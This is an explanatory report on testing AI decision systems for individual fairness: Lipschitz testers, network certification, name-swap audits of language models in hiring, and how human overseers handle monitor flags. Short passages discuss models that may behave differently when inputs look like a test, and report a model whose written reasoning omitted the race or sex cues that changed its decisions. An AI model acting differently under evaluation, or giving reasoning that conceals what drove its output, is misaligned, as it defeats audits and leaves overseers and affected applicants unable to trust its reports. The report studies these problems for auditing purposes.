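Jha and Raskhodnikova (2011) began the theoretical study of how many runs a black-box test of the Lipschitz rule needs, in *Testing and Reconstruction of Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data Privacy*. They note that deciding exactly whether a program obeys the rule is impossible in general. Even for a fixed circuit with finitely many inputs, no computationally feasible way to decide this was known.

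They therefore set an easier task. The tester must accept every program that satisfies the rule and must usually reject any program that is ε-far from it. A program is ε-far if making it satisfy the rule would require changing its outputs on at least a fraction ε of all possible inputs. For programs with d yes-or-no features, their tester mainly picks random pairs of inputs that differ in one feature and checks whether the outputs differ too much. With only three possible scores, the number of runs grows in proportion to d ÷ ε. They also prove that the number of runs any tester needs is at least proportional to d.

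*Optimal bounds for monotonicity and Lipschitz testing over hypercubes and hypergrids* (2012) later extended this to features with k values each and any numerical score. Its tester needs a number of runs proportional to (d × log k) ÷ ε, which matches the known lower bounds. With 20 features of 100 values each and an ε of 1 per cent, that is about 13,000 times a constant, compared with 10⁴⁰ possible inputs.

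The test takes less work because it checks a much weaker claim. A program that passes may still break the rule on almost 1 per cent of its possible inputs, which here means up to 10³⁸ descriptions, and Alexa's could be one of them. The percentage also counts all possible inputs equally, including those that describe nobody.

A second weakness is that these testers may reject a program with only a few violations, as most real systems probably have. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (2023) presents the first nontrivial tester that tolerates them. It separates programs within ε of the rule from those more than 2.01ε away. The number of runs it needs grows roughly as 2 to the power √d, where d is the number of features. For 400 yes-or-no features, that is about a million runs, before further factors.

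### Proofs about neural networks

Certification is a mathematical proof that no violation exists in a stated region of inputs. It requires access to the system's internals. A tiny network with one unit shows how such a proof can cover infinitely many people. Let x be an applicant's income on a scale from 0 to 1, and let z be a protected attribute that is either 0 or 1:

score = 0.5 × max(0, x + 0.04z − 0.5)

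The unit is on if the sum is positive, and otherwise it outputs zero. For two people with the same income but different values of z, there are three possibilities:

- If x is at most 0.46, the unit is off for both and the gap is 0.
- If x is at least 0.50, it is on for both and the gap is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02.
- Between these values it is on only for the person with z = 1, and the gap is between 0 and 0.02.

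These cases cover every income, so the gap never exceeds 0.02. If the rule allows 0.05, the network is certified with respect to z.

Larger networks have too many cases to list. A network with 318 units can have up to 2³¹⁸ on-off patterns, a number with 96 digits. Solvers avoid checking most of them individually by ruling out large groups at once. Fairify gives its solver two copies of the network, requires their inputs to match on everything except the protected attributes, and checks whether the outputs can differ. HyFair, the tool in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, writes the two copies as linear equations with a 0-or-1 switch for each unit, and solves for the largest possible gap between the outputs. The largest gap found by a search is only a lower bound on that number. A method that John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha published in 2020 also verifies individual fairness, but Biewer and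 colleagues point out that it assesses the whole system instead of one person, and that it does not work for every type of model.

HyFair's developers compared it with Fairify on 20 networks of 10 to 318 units, trained on census or bank marketing records. HyFair found more discriminatory pairs in 17 of the networks, often much faster. In one census network, HyFair took half a second on average to find its first pair, while Fairify took 82 seconds.

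The results also show how easily a failed search can be mistaken for a proof. HyFair found no discriminatory pair in two of the bank networks, and the paper describes both as certified. But its table shows that Fairify found discriminatory pairs in both. Either the tools tested slightly different conditions, or HyFair's solver stopped without completing a proof. The paper acknowledges that its certification depends on a time limit and on the starting point, and a completed proof would depend on neither. Together, the two tools found at least one discriminatory pair in each of the 20 networks.

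After finding a pair, HyFair also measures how arbitrary the treatment is by searching for a person whose score changes as much as possible across different values of the protected attributes. It then counts the clusters these scores form, treating scores as distinct if they differ by more than 0.05. In six of the twelve census networks, it found someone whose scores fell into 20 clusters, the maximum in these experiments. Changing only that person's protected attributes could produce almost any score from 0 to 1.

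Such extreme cases can be very rare. In another census network, the search found an average of 2,245 people with discriminatory outcomes, of whom about four reached that network's maximum of 19 clusters. An examiner who stopped at the first violation would probably have underestimated the problem. Retraining the network on the discovered cases reduced the count to 1,244 but raised the maximum to 20 clusters. Rules that make the system refuse to decide in the regions where it is most arbitrary were more successful, and were the most effective at reducing the maximum in 67 per cent of the networks.

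Network size is the main obstacle to wider use of verification. According to *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, verification usually fails for networks with more than 1,000 units, while the paper's monitor, Clemont, has checked the decisions of a network with over 350 million parameters.

Certifying the treatment of one person should be easier. Alexa's description and score are fixed, so the solver needs only one copy of the network and has to consider only inputs close to hers. Tools for such local proofs already exist. HyFair's developers rightly consider them insufficient for certifying a whole system, but Unica's question is local. If the university could obtain the network, it could try to prove that nobody similar to Alexa gets a very different score, and use the search only if the proof takes too long.

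### What even a complete search misses

A complete search or a proof shows only whether the system satisfies the chosen rule. Like a shorter search, it uses Alexa's description as recorded, so it cannot detect whether a school graded her too harshly or a clerk mistyped her test result.

The rule also permits a system to mistreat everyone in a region equally. Suppose the university's system takes 0.2 off the score of every applicant with a foreign degree, and the examiner has decided that foreign and domestic degrees are not comparable. The search then compares these applicants only with others who received the same penalty. Even if the degrees are comparable, the search misses the penalty when the tolerance function allows a gap of 0.2 between an applicant with a foreign degree and a counterpart with a domestic one.

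A fairness rule can be so weak that passing it means almost nothing. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2022) examines a version of individual fairness that requires equal predictions only for people with exactly the same true chance of an outcome. As the system takes more features into account, fewer people share the same chance and the rule becomes easier to satisfy, until every system passes if no two people share the same chance.

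A result also applies only to the version of the system that the examiner tested. A system that can recognise test inputs could behave differently on them than on real ones.

A complete search also misses differences between groups, such as those that Dwork and colleagues' lender produced while obeying the individual rule. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* tests whether average predictions or errors differ between groups by more than chance would explain. On school grades, the test found significant differences between the sexes with several models. But a group test cannot replace an individual one. In the census experiment of *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, a classifier trained to treat groups equally had almost no gap between the sexes on a standard measure of error rates. Yet its average statistic on the individual test was 5.71,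 well above the ordinary network's 3.68.

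## Testing systems that read free text

Alexa's description consists of three numbers. A university could instead give her transcript, personal statement and references to a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text, and ask for a score out of 100. A monitor could still alter her application and compare the scores, but this would be harder because clues to her sex or background may appear anywhere in the documents, no formula gives the distance between two personal statements, and the model may score the same application 71 on one run and 64 on the next.

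### Making a counterpart of a document

Most examiners swap names and pronouns, much as economists did with paper résumés. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues started with 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district, each with a résumé and a transcript of interview answers. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes, choosing from twenty names strongly typical of each group. To check that the swaps worked, they asked the language models to state each applicant's race and sex. The answers matched the intended group more than 90 per cent of the time in most cases.

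In an invented example of how a swap can go wrong, Margaret Doyle applies to manage a laboratory, and an examiner's program rewrites her application as Liam Doyle's.

| Part of the application | Original | After the swap | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Margaret Doyle | Liam Doyle | Liam sounds decades younger |
| College | Wellesley | Wellesley | It is a women's college |
| Reference | "She covered for Dr Lee during her illness" | "He covered for Dr Lee during his illness" | Dr Lee's sex has changed too |
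| Career break | Two years at home with her children | Two years at home with his children | Such breaks are less common among men |

If a text scores higher when Margaret is renamed Liam, the model may be reacting to the younger-sounding name rather than to gender. Names can also suggest social class, so it is hard to attribute a gap between two names to race alone. Other details can contradict the new name, as when the text says Margaret attended Wellesley, a women's college. Replacing Wellesley with a mixed college removes the contradiction but may change how good her education looks.

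Gaebler and colleagues dealt with this by replacing the real college in every version with one of three similarly ranked Texas universities, chosen at random. They also blanked out mentions of spouses, parenthood and ethnic background. This makes the versions comparable, but none is the application the employer received. A monitor that did this for Margaret would compare two edited applications, and the gap might be different for her original one.

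Removing names from every application before the model reads it doesn't solve the problem either. Gaebler and colleagues could still predict race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added an alumni network to anonymised résumés. The models favoured applicants linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white and of broadly comparable standing. A name swap cannot detect this bias in a system that deletes names before scoring.

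Templates avoid leftover clues because the examiner writes the whole text. For *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (2023), Tamkin, Askell and colleagues had a language model draft 96 descriptions of decisions, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa, with gaps for age, race and gender. They kept 70 and filled the gaps with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, which gave 9,450 questions. Templates suit testing before release, but the short paragraphs they produce are poor substitutes for Margaret's actual file.

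In some languages, changing a person's sex in a text requires rewriting the words that describe them. The French for "an experienced consultant" is "un consultant expérimenté" for a man and "une consultante expérimentée" for a woman. For *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to make 669 such counterparts of invented freelancer profiles in five languages. The model sometimes altered technical terms, changed the sex of other people in the text or disturbed the layout, so one researcher checked every counterpart. Age would be harder to change, because a profile with 25 years of experience cannot plausibly belong to a 28-year-old.

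Automatic rewriting can also change an applicant's merits. *GenFair* (Srinivasan and Abdel, 2025) fills 15 templates and then alters the resulting text with rules that substitute, negate or exaggerate attributes. In one example, a female beginner engineer in severe financial hardship becomes a male senior engineer in ordinary hardship. In another, a nurse who "is recognized" for patient care becomes one who "is not recognized". GenFair counts a fault whenever the emotional tone of the model's reply changes, although a sensible adviser might well answer these people differently.

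It reported faults in 73 per cent of pairs with GPT-4 and 69 per cent with Llama 3, compared with 54 and 51 per cent for plain templates. Srinivasan and Abdel treat the higher rates as better detection, but some of the extra faults may be false alarms. They also collected only one reply per text. A change of tone is weak evidence about a decision.

### Measuring the distance between two texts

When two versions of a text differ only in name and pronouns, an examiner can declare the distance between them to be zero, on the ground that these details should not matter. The permitted gap between the system's outputs is then the tolerance function's value at zero. A monitor that also varies Margaret's experience or the wording of her statement needs a way to measure distance.

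The distance between two written applications is better measured by counting changes in facts than by counting changed characters. Changing "led a team of 3" to "led a team of 30" adds one character but makes the applicant a much stronger candidate, while a paraphrase can change every sentence without changing her merits. If the examiner created the counterpart by adding one year of work, the two applications differ by one year, and the distances used for ordinary records apply. But counting facts ignores anything outside the list of facts, including the quality of the writing, which may be a legitimate reason for a different score.

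An embedding covers the whole text. It is a list of numbers, usually hundreds of them, that a model computes so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual distance between two embeddings u and v is

1 − (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|),

where |u| is the length of u. For the tiny embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives 1 − 24 ÷ 25 = 0.04.

The weakness of embeddings is that they can reflect an applicant's sex as well as her skills. Jouanneau and colleagues used embeddings to rank freelancers for projects. They placed each twin in turn among the same competitors and recorded how much the rank changed.

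| Embedding model | Average shift in English | Average shift in French | French cases with both twins in the top ten, when at least one was |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base) | 0.41 places | 525 places | 20% |
| BGE-m3 | 0.17 | 152 | 59% |
| Arctic Embed (v2, large) | 0.04 | 114 | 74% |
| Qwen3 Embedding | 0.46 | 106 | 83% |

Most of the large shifts happened far below the positions a recruiter would look at, but many reached the top ten (last column). E5 almost always favoured the masculine version in French. Arctic Embed had almost no consistent preference, so its shifts would largely cancel out in a comparison of men and women as groups. The English results are only mildly reassuring, because the English twins differed by just a few pronouns and the test did not vary names.

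These results also matter when choosing a distance measure. If an examiner used E5 to measure the distance between French twins, grammatical gender alone would increase it. The tolerance function would then allow a larger gap between their scores, so bias in the distance measure could hide the same bias in the system under test.

The examiner can instead ask people whether two texts show equal merit, but people disagree about merit. Jouanneau and colleagues had three people rate how well the profile suited the project in 80 pairs. On average, two raters agreed on whether a profile was suitable 81 per cent of the time. A language model agreed with the raters 85 per cent of the time, so it may be an affordable replacement. But a model used as the judge may have the same biases as the model under test, and also wrongly rate Margaret's experience as weaker than Liam's.

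### When the same application gets different scores

A language model usually picks each word at random according to a set of probabilities. According to the *Supplemental Material for "Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities"* by Gaebler and colleagues, this randomness made ratings of the same applicant vary by about 0.5 points on a 1-to-5 scale.

This undermines the simplest form of the test. Suppose a model's scores for any one application have a standard deviation of 5 points, and Liam's true average is 2 points above Margaret's. If the examiner runs each version once, Margaret will still score higher 39 per cent of the time. Two runs of her unaltered application will differ by 5.6 points on average. A single excessive gap is therefore weak evidence of a violation here, although it would be proof in a system that always gives the same application the same score.

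The examiner therefore has to compare averages over many runs. The number of runs needed for each version is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ ÷ δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the true gap. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. With σ = 5 and δ = 2, n is 2 × 7.84 × 6.25 = 98. A gap of 1 point would take 392 runs of each version, and a gap of 5 points only 16.

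Two versions with the same average score can still have different chances of passing. If Margaret scores 60 on every run while Liam scores 50 or 70 with equal probability, both average 60, but only Liam ever passes a threshold of 65. Dwork and colleagues wrote their original rule for programs whose output varies in this way, and it compares the probabilities of each outcome. Estimating these probabilities takes more runs. To tell a 50 per cent chance of an interview from a 60 per cent chance with the same reliability, the examiner needs about 384 runs of each version.

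Some models let the examiner read the probability of each answer, which avoids repeated sampling. Tamkin and colleagues recorded how likely the model was to answer "yes" to each question. Otherwise the examiner can set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, to zero, so that it always picks the most probable word. This makes the answers repeatable, but a model with a 51 per cent chance of answering "yes" will then always say yes, and one with a 49 per cent chance will always say no. The results also may not apply to an employer who uses a higher temperature.

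### What repeated runs cost a monitor

A search through 3,000 counterparts, with 98 runs of each, takes 294,000 runs, or 3.4 days for a single applicant at one second per run. The search would also produce false alarms. Even if the system ignored every alteration, about 150 of the 3,000 comparisons would look significant at the 5 per cent level by chance, and a monitor that returns the worst counterpart would return one of these.

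A faster approach is to search with one or two runs per counterpart, choose the most suspicious one, and then run it and the original application 98 more times each. The examiner judges the gap only on the new runs. Because these weren't used to choose the counterpart, the false alarm rate for that applicant stays at 5 per cent. The confirmation takes 196 runs, or a little over three minutes at one second each. The short search may still pick a counterpart whose gap arose by chance and miss one with a real gap.

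For a name swap, the examiner should also vary the name. If all 98 altered applications say "Liam Doyle", the result may depend on that name. Using twenty men's names with five runs each takes almost the same number of runs and covers variation both between names and between runs.

A confirmed gap shows that the model tends to score Liam higher, but not why Margaret got the score the employer acted on. If her average is 71 and she received 66, chance lowered her score more than her sex did, and an identical applicant might have received 76 the same morning. An employer can reduce this unfairness by averaging several runs for every applicant. Averaging 25 runs reduces the standard deviation from 5 points to 1.

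### Audits of language models in hiring

Early audits found bias, though often not in the direction that experiments on human employers would suggest. Tamkin and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, a 2023 model from Anthropic, and found that it favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The effects of race were much smaller when only a name indicated it than when the text stated it. Rewriting the questions in other styles changed the size of the effects but not their direction. Telling the model that discrimination was illegal removed most of these effects, and its decisions still had a correlation of about 0.92 with the original ones.

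Gaebler and colleagues first tested eight models on their teaching applications and later extended the work to eleven. Most models rated women and minority applicants moderately higher. The gaps corresponded to differences of a few percentage points in hiring rates, and these differences were largest at the strictest cutoffs. For GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interviews, told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidance, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. In the journal version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), they suggest that training intended to correct bias causes the pattern, but they did not test this.

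Karvonen and Marks showed that the text around a résumé can affect how a model treats candidates of different races. They gave models real résumés from information technology workers, varied the names, and always included an instruction against bias. With a plain prompt, the gaps between races were close to zero. When they added Meta's name, location and published culture statement, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The gap for a smaller model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points. Asking the three larger models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it came back when the models were also told to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

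Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its written reasoning never mentioned either. They had more success editing models' internal activity. From a separate set of texts, they computed the average difference in activity between Black and white candidates, and between men and women. They then shifted the activity for each new applicant to the midpoint between the groups, which kept the gaps below 2.5 points. They computed this correction from texts with names or stated identities, but it also reduced the gap between applicants from different colleges, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the college.

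The largest recent comparison is *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), by Gao, Jiang and Yan. They paired invented candidates who were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name, and asked 14 models whether to call each one for an interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for about 6,000 real job advertisements, at a temperature of zero. The table shows five of the models. A positive gap means the model favoured candidates with white names.

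| Model | Released | Gap (points) | Only the white name got a yes | Only the Black name got a yes | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 | 953 | 443 | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b | August 2025 | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 | 871 | 904 | 7.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B | March 2026 | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | 2.3% |

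GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured white names. Nine of the others favoured Black names and four showed no significant gap. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, by 1.92 points. Ten of the twelve other models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

To test whether a gap could be due to chance, Gao and colleagues looked only at the pairs with different answers. If b pairs favour the white name and c favour the Black one, they compute

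(|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

and call the gap significant at the 5 per cent level if the result is above 3.84. GPT-3.5 gets 509² ÷ 1,396 = 186, and GPT-5.4-mini gets 32² ÷ 1,775 = 0.6.

GPT-5.4-mini treats the two groups alike by this test, yet changing the name changed its answer for 7.4 per cent of pairs, more than for GPT-3.5. An employer who compared selection rates by race, as New York City's law on automated hiring requires, would see almost no difference. Under individual fairness, each of the 1,775 candidates for whom the answer changed would have a strong complaint. Gemma-4 has a significant gap between the groups but changes its answer far less often.

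These individual changes do not prove that race mattered in each case. Gao and colleagues did not compare two white names or two Black names, so some answers might have changed with any new name. An arbitrary reaction to a name is still unfair to the person with that name, but it is a different problem from racial bias. The researchers also required one-word answers and switched off the hidden reasoning of the GPT-5 models, and the newest model they tested dates from April 2026. Employers who let newer models reason at length may see different results.

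### Why the findings point in different directions

Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how companies train newer models. However, their evidence for the earlier pattern comes from one model, GPT-3.5, and other experiments do not fit that pattern. Claude 2.0, which also dates from 2023, favoured people who were not white, and GPT-3.5 itself favoured women and minorities when Gaebler and colleagues tested it. The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but they also used different jobs, documents and questions, so the model's age cannot be the whole explanation.

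Results also depend on the task. *What's in a Name?* (2024) asked models for advice about named people, not for hiring decisions. Across 42 prompts, the models gave less favourable advice for names associated with women and racial minorities, and the least favourable for those associated with Black women. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, researchers summarise their résumé experiment with about 361,000 invented candidates, in which models favoured women but disadvantaged Black men. An audit that pooled Black men with Black women could miss the disadvantage to Black men.

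The clearest evidence concerns how the text reveals a person's identity. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice to three models. They indicated the user's race by a first name, an explicit statement, earlier conversations, or rewriting the request in African American English. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two of these cues led to clearly opposite conclusions about which race fared better. An audit of race that used only one kind of cue would have contradicted the majority of cues 32 per cent of the time.

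One reason is that models often do not infer the intended identity. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race, with "unknown" as an option. The table shows how often two of the models identified users as Black when the cue was meant to suggest a Black user.

| Cue | Llama-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit statement | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
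| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| Earlier conversations | under 2% | under 2% |

Gaebler and colleagues got far higher rates with full names chosen for their strong associations. A first name alone may leave a model unsure, so a small gap in such a test may only mean the cue was weak.

The cues also change more than identity. Translating requests into African American English altered their reading level, which helped predict the answers for every model and task. The third model, OLMo 2, never predicted that users who wrote in this dialect were Black, yet the dialect produced larger gaps in its answers than in the other two models' answers. Users of the dialect fared better in two of the three tasks and worse in the other. It would be wrong to explain these gaps as a reaction to race. Tonneau and colleagues recommend testing several realistic cues and reporting each result separately.

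### Whether models answer differently in a test

A language model might also behave better when an application looks like a fairness test. A short résumé with a racially distinctive name and a warning about discrimination resembles many published experiments, and the model's training data may have included descriptions of them. Karvonen and Marks's results fit this explanation, since the gaps appeared once the prompts became more realistic. But they did not measure whether the models recognised a test. The company details could have changed the answers for other reasons, although removing Meta's statements about diversity made little difference.

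To separate the two explanations, an examiner would have to measure the probability a model assigns to each prompt being a test, then compare the gaps across prompts that differ in that probability but describe the same job and candidates. An employer's monitor can avoid much of this difficulty by sending Margaret's counterparts through the same prompt as real applications, with the same company details and settings.

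## What a human overseer does with a flag

After the monitor flags an application, a human overseer has to decide whether the system wronged the applicant and what to do about it. Researchers have studied this step far less than the search for gaps.

### Three flagged applicants

Biewer and colleagues go through Unica's decision about each of the three applicants whom the monitor flags. (The John in this story is not the job applicant in the hiring example.)

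| Applicant | Score | Counterpart's score | What Unica finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | low, facing rejection | high enough to pass | The only difference is the university. Most students at Alexa's are people of colour, unlike those at the counterpart's. | possible racial discrimination |
| John | average | much lower | He attended a notorious online university, has a grade average of 1.8 and got 13% in the test. | Unica rejects him |
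| Eugene | top | average | His record does not seem to merit a top score. | no change, since he would pass either way |

The story doesn't say what Unica does for Alexa. The obvious remedy is to cancel the automatic rejection and send her application to the admissions committee. Before that, Unica should check that Alexa's record is correct and ask whether anything could justify a lower score for the higher-ranked university.

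She should also look at other applicants from Alexa's university. If the system marks that university down, all of them should show a similar gap, yet the monitor flagged only Alexa. Either nobody else applied from there, or the system marks the university down only in combination with grades and test results like hers. Running the system once more for each of the others, with the university changed, would help to tell which explanation is right.

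In John's case, the flag shows only that a similar person would have scored much lower. Unica concludes from reading his file that he is a poor candidate. Other weak applicants may also have average scores, but nobody rereads their files unless a similar person would have scored very differently.

Eugene's flag is harmless only if the university ignores the scores of everyone who passes the threshold. If a committee later uses the same scores to award funding, another student could miss out on a grant because Eugene's score is inflated.

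### Why better treatment is harder to correct

Correcting Alexa's treatment only requires the committee to read one more application. Correcting John's takes away a chance he already had, although he did nothing to cause the error. Philosophers call it levelling down when someone restores equality by making one person worse off and nobody better off. Rejecting John may avoid this if places are scarce, because someone else can have his. But Unica is applying a threshold, not filling a fixed number of places, so rejecting him may not benefit anyone else.

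The evidence against John is also weaker than it looks, because his score may be too high or his counterpart's may be too low. If the counterpart's is too low, that is the score to correct, but the counterpart doesn't exist, and John's score should stay as it is.

The two possible mistakes also have different consequences. If Unica wrongly lets Alexa through, the committee can still turn her down. If Unica wrongly rejects John, nobody looks at his application again, and he is unlikely to complain because he doesn't know that the system gave him a passing score. It would be safer to mix his file in with several others, give them to a colleague who sees neither the score nor the flag, and reject him only if the colleague would. The university can report the fault to the system's developers whatever it decides about John.

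### How many flags are right

All three flags in the story lead Unica to a real fault, which would be unusual in practice. Suppose the system treats 40 of the 4,096 applicants unfairly. Suppose also that the monitor catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others. It then flags 32 applicants correctly and about 81 wrongly, so only about 28 per cent of its flags are right.

A wrong flag here marks a real breach of the chosen rule, but in a case where the rule gives the wrong result, for example because the counterpart describes a person who could not exist.

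The share of right flags depends heavily on how common unfair treatment is, even if the monitor works equally well each time:

| Applicants treated unfairly | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 82 | 4% |
| 40 | 32 | 81 | 28% |
| 400 | 320 | 74 | 81% |

So as developers repair a system, a larger share of the remaining flags will be wrong. An overseer who has dismissed 20 in a row may dismiss the next one without reading it properly. Reducing wrong flags helps more than catching every unfair case. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of applicants instead of 2 per cent, 61 per cent of its flags would be right, compared with 33 per cent if it caught all 40 unfair cases but still wrongly flagged 2 per cent.

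The flags save a great deal of work, even though only 28 per cent of them point to unfair cases. At five minutes each, Unica could review all 113 flagged files in about nine and a half hours and would see 32 unfair cases. In 113 files chosen at random, she would see about one.

### Telling right flags from wrong ones

An overseer who sees an unfair case may not recognise it as unfair. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well an overseer can tell unfair outputs from fair ones, from response bias, which is how readily she calls an output unfair. A count of correct decisions combines the two.

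The standard measure of sensitivity is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of unfair cases she recognises, F is the share of fair cases she wrongly calls unfair, and z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. Suppose Unica confirms 75 per cent of the right flags and 25 per cent of the wrong ones. Then d′ = 0.67 + 0.67 ≈ 1.35. With the same sensitivity, she could be stricter or more lenient about what she confirms:

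| Unica's approach | Right flags confirmed (of 32) | Wrong flags confirmed (of 81) | Share of confirmed flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16 | 7 | 70% |
| Neutral | 24 | 20 | 55% |
| Lenient | 29 | 38 | 43% |

Telling an overseer to take fairness more seriously may only make her overrule the system more often, both when it has wronged someone and when it hasn't. To help more of the people it wrongs without overruling more sound decisions, she needs to get better at telling the two cases apart, which might come from more time, better training or more informative evidence. A monitor's red warning might just make her more suspicious, while a well-chosen counterpart might help her see what went wrong.

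### How professionals respond to a biased system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, report an experiment in three stages:

1. In February 2023, 528 people in Italy and Germany did a timed adding task and played a game that measured whether they would repay money entrusted to them.
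2. The researchers used the results to train a "generic" AI system, which took account of sex and nationality, and a "fair" one, which did not. The generic system strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.
3. That summer, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of these people and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI advice, a third had the fair system and a third had the generic one.

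The professionals followed the fair system no more often than the generic one, and they often ignored both. Even when the system rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time.

The AI's advice still influenced the overseers. Without it, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair system, they no longer favoured women, but their nationality bias did not decrease. With the generic system, they favoured men and discriminated more against Italians.

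The researchers had warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and the screen showed how the system graded each characteristic, including sex. The system still influenced users despite the general warning and the visible grades. A flag is more specific because it shows that a particular person would have scored differently, but this experiment didn't test flags.

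The design may also have discouraged the professionals from intervening. They earned money according to how well the chosen applicant had done, and most would have earned more by always following either system. They were also choosing between two people, whereas Unica reviews decisions that a system has already made.

In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), concludes that individual oversight is insufficient and recommends rules, training and continuous monitoring of outcomes.

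An overseer may also share the system's bias. At a workshop described in AlgoSoc's *Interactive workshop* (2025), participants studied two real systems, one in healthcare and one in welfare. They concluded that developers had built both on the biased intuitions of the people who were supposed to check them. If the university had trained its system on Unica's past decisions, the low score for Alexa's university might look normal to Unica.

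### Finding a bias without understanding it

In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested FairAware, a dashboard that shows how a job-matching program treats different groups. It includes two measures of individual fairness: the share of a person's nearest neighbours who got the same recommendation, and how often changing a protected attribute changes the result. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and built known biases into the data, so they could check the answers.

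In one study, 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers had to choose an attribute and name the group that suffered the most bias. Forty-two of the 70 named the right group, 14 gave unclear answers, such as "gender" instead of "female", and 14 were wrong. Only time spent on the task significantly predicted success in the main analysis, although the successful participants also tended to be younger. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers.

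The participants understood the dashboard poorly. Their median score on a test of how it worked was 39.6 per cent before they used it and 43.2 per cent afterwards. How well they felt they understood it correlated more strongly with their previous familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26).

Participants could find the right group because the dashboard displayed the worst scores prominently. Unica could similarly see that Alexa's counterpart scored higher without knowing what the distance measure ignores, and she then couldn't judge whether the comparison was sound. Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short comprehension questions into such tools. Before Unica confirms a flag, the monitor could show her questions about which features differ and which of the two people the system favoured. The study used a single online session with no consequences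 for anyone, so people who use a tool every week might learn more.

Neither experiment tested the Saarbrücken monitor. Biewer and colleagues wrote that they were working on a version for a real system and planned to compare hiring decisions made with and without it. They do not appear to have published a user study since. In 2024, Baum and colleagues mainly restated the earlier work.

*Unbiasing on the Fly* (Mamman, Basri and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement, in which a reviewer sees counterparts who differ in protected attributes, along with an explanation of each prediction, and can override the system. It too is a concept that has not yet been validated. Baumeister and colleagues, another Saarbrücken group, have built a working tool, FairMon, but it monitors group fairness rather than individual fairness. They argue that earlier monitoring tools have critical shortcomings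 because their developers did not design them for human oversight.

A useful trial of the monitor would compare overseers who get no flags, flags alone, and flags with counterparts. It would also need to include wrong flags, because otherwise an overseer who confirmed every flag would get a perfect result.

### Trusting the cases without a flag

In the base-rate example, the system has treated eight of the 3,983 applicants the monitor leaves unflagged unfairly. That is about one in 500, so Unica can reasonably worry less about this group. But if she stops reading their files, she may miss problems that the monitor was never designed to detect.

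Suppose 60 applicants have a mistake in their records, such as a mistyped test result. Unica would normally notice 20 of these mistakes by skimming every file. If the monitor leads her to skim only flagged files, she will miss nearly all 20. This would offset most of the benefit of the 24 correct flags she confirms with a neutral approach.

Biewer and colleagues warn that the display should not suggest that the monitor has proved that an applicant was treated fairly. Their normalised score could easily give that impression, since a perfect 1 may only mean that the search found no violation. A message such as "3,000 counterparts tried, no violation found" would be more accurate than a green tick.

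The university could also add some unflagged files to Unica's pile without marking them. This would keep her in the habit of reading ordinary cases, but it would be a poor way to estimate how many unfair cases the monitor misses, because a random sample of 100 unflagged files would contain only 0.2 such cases on average.

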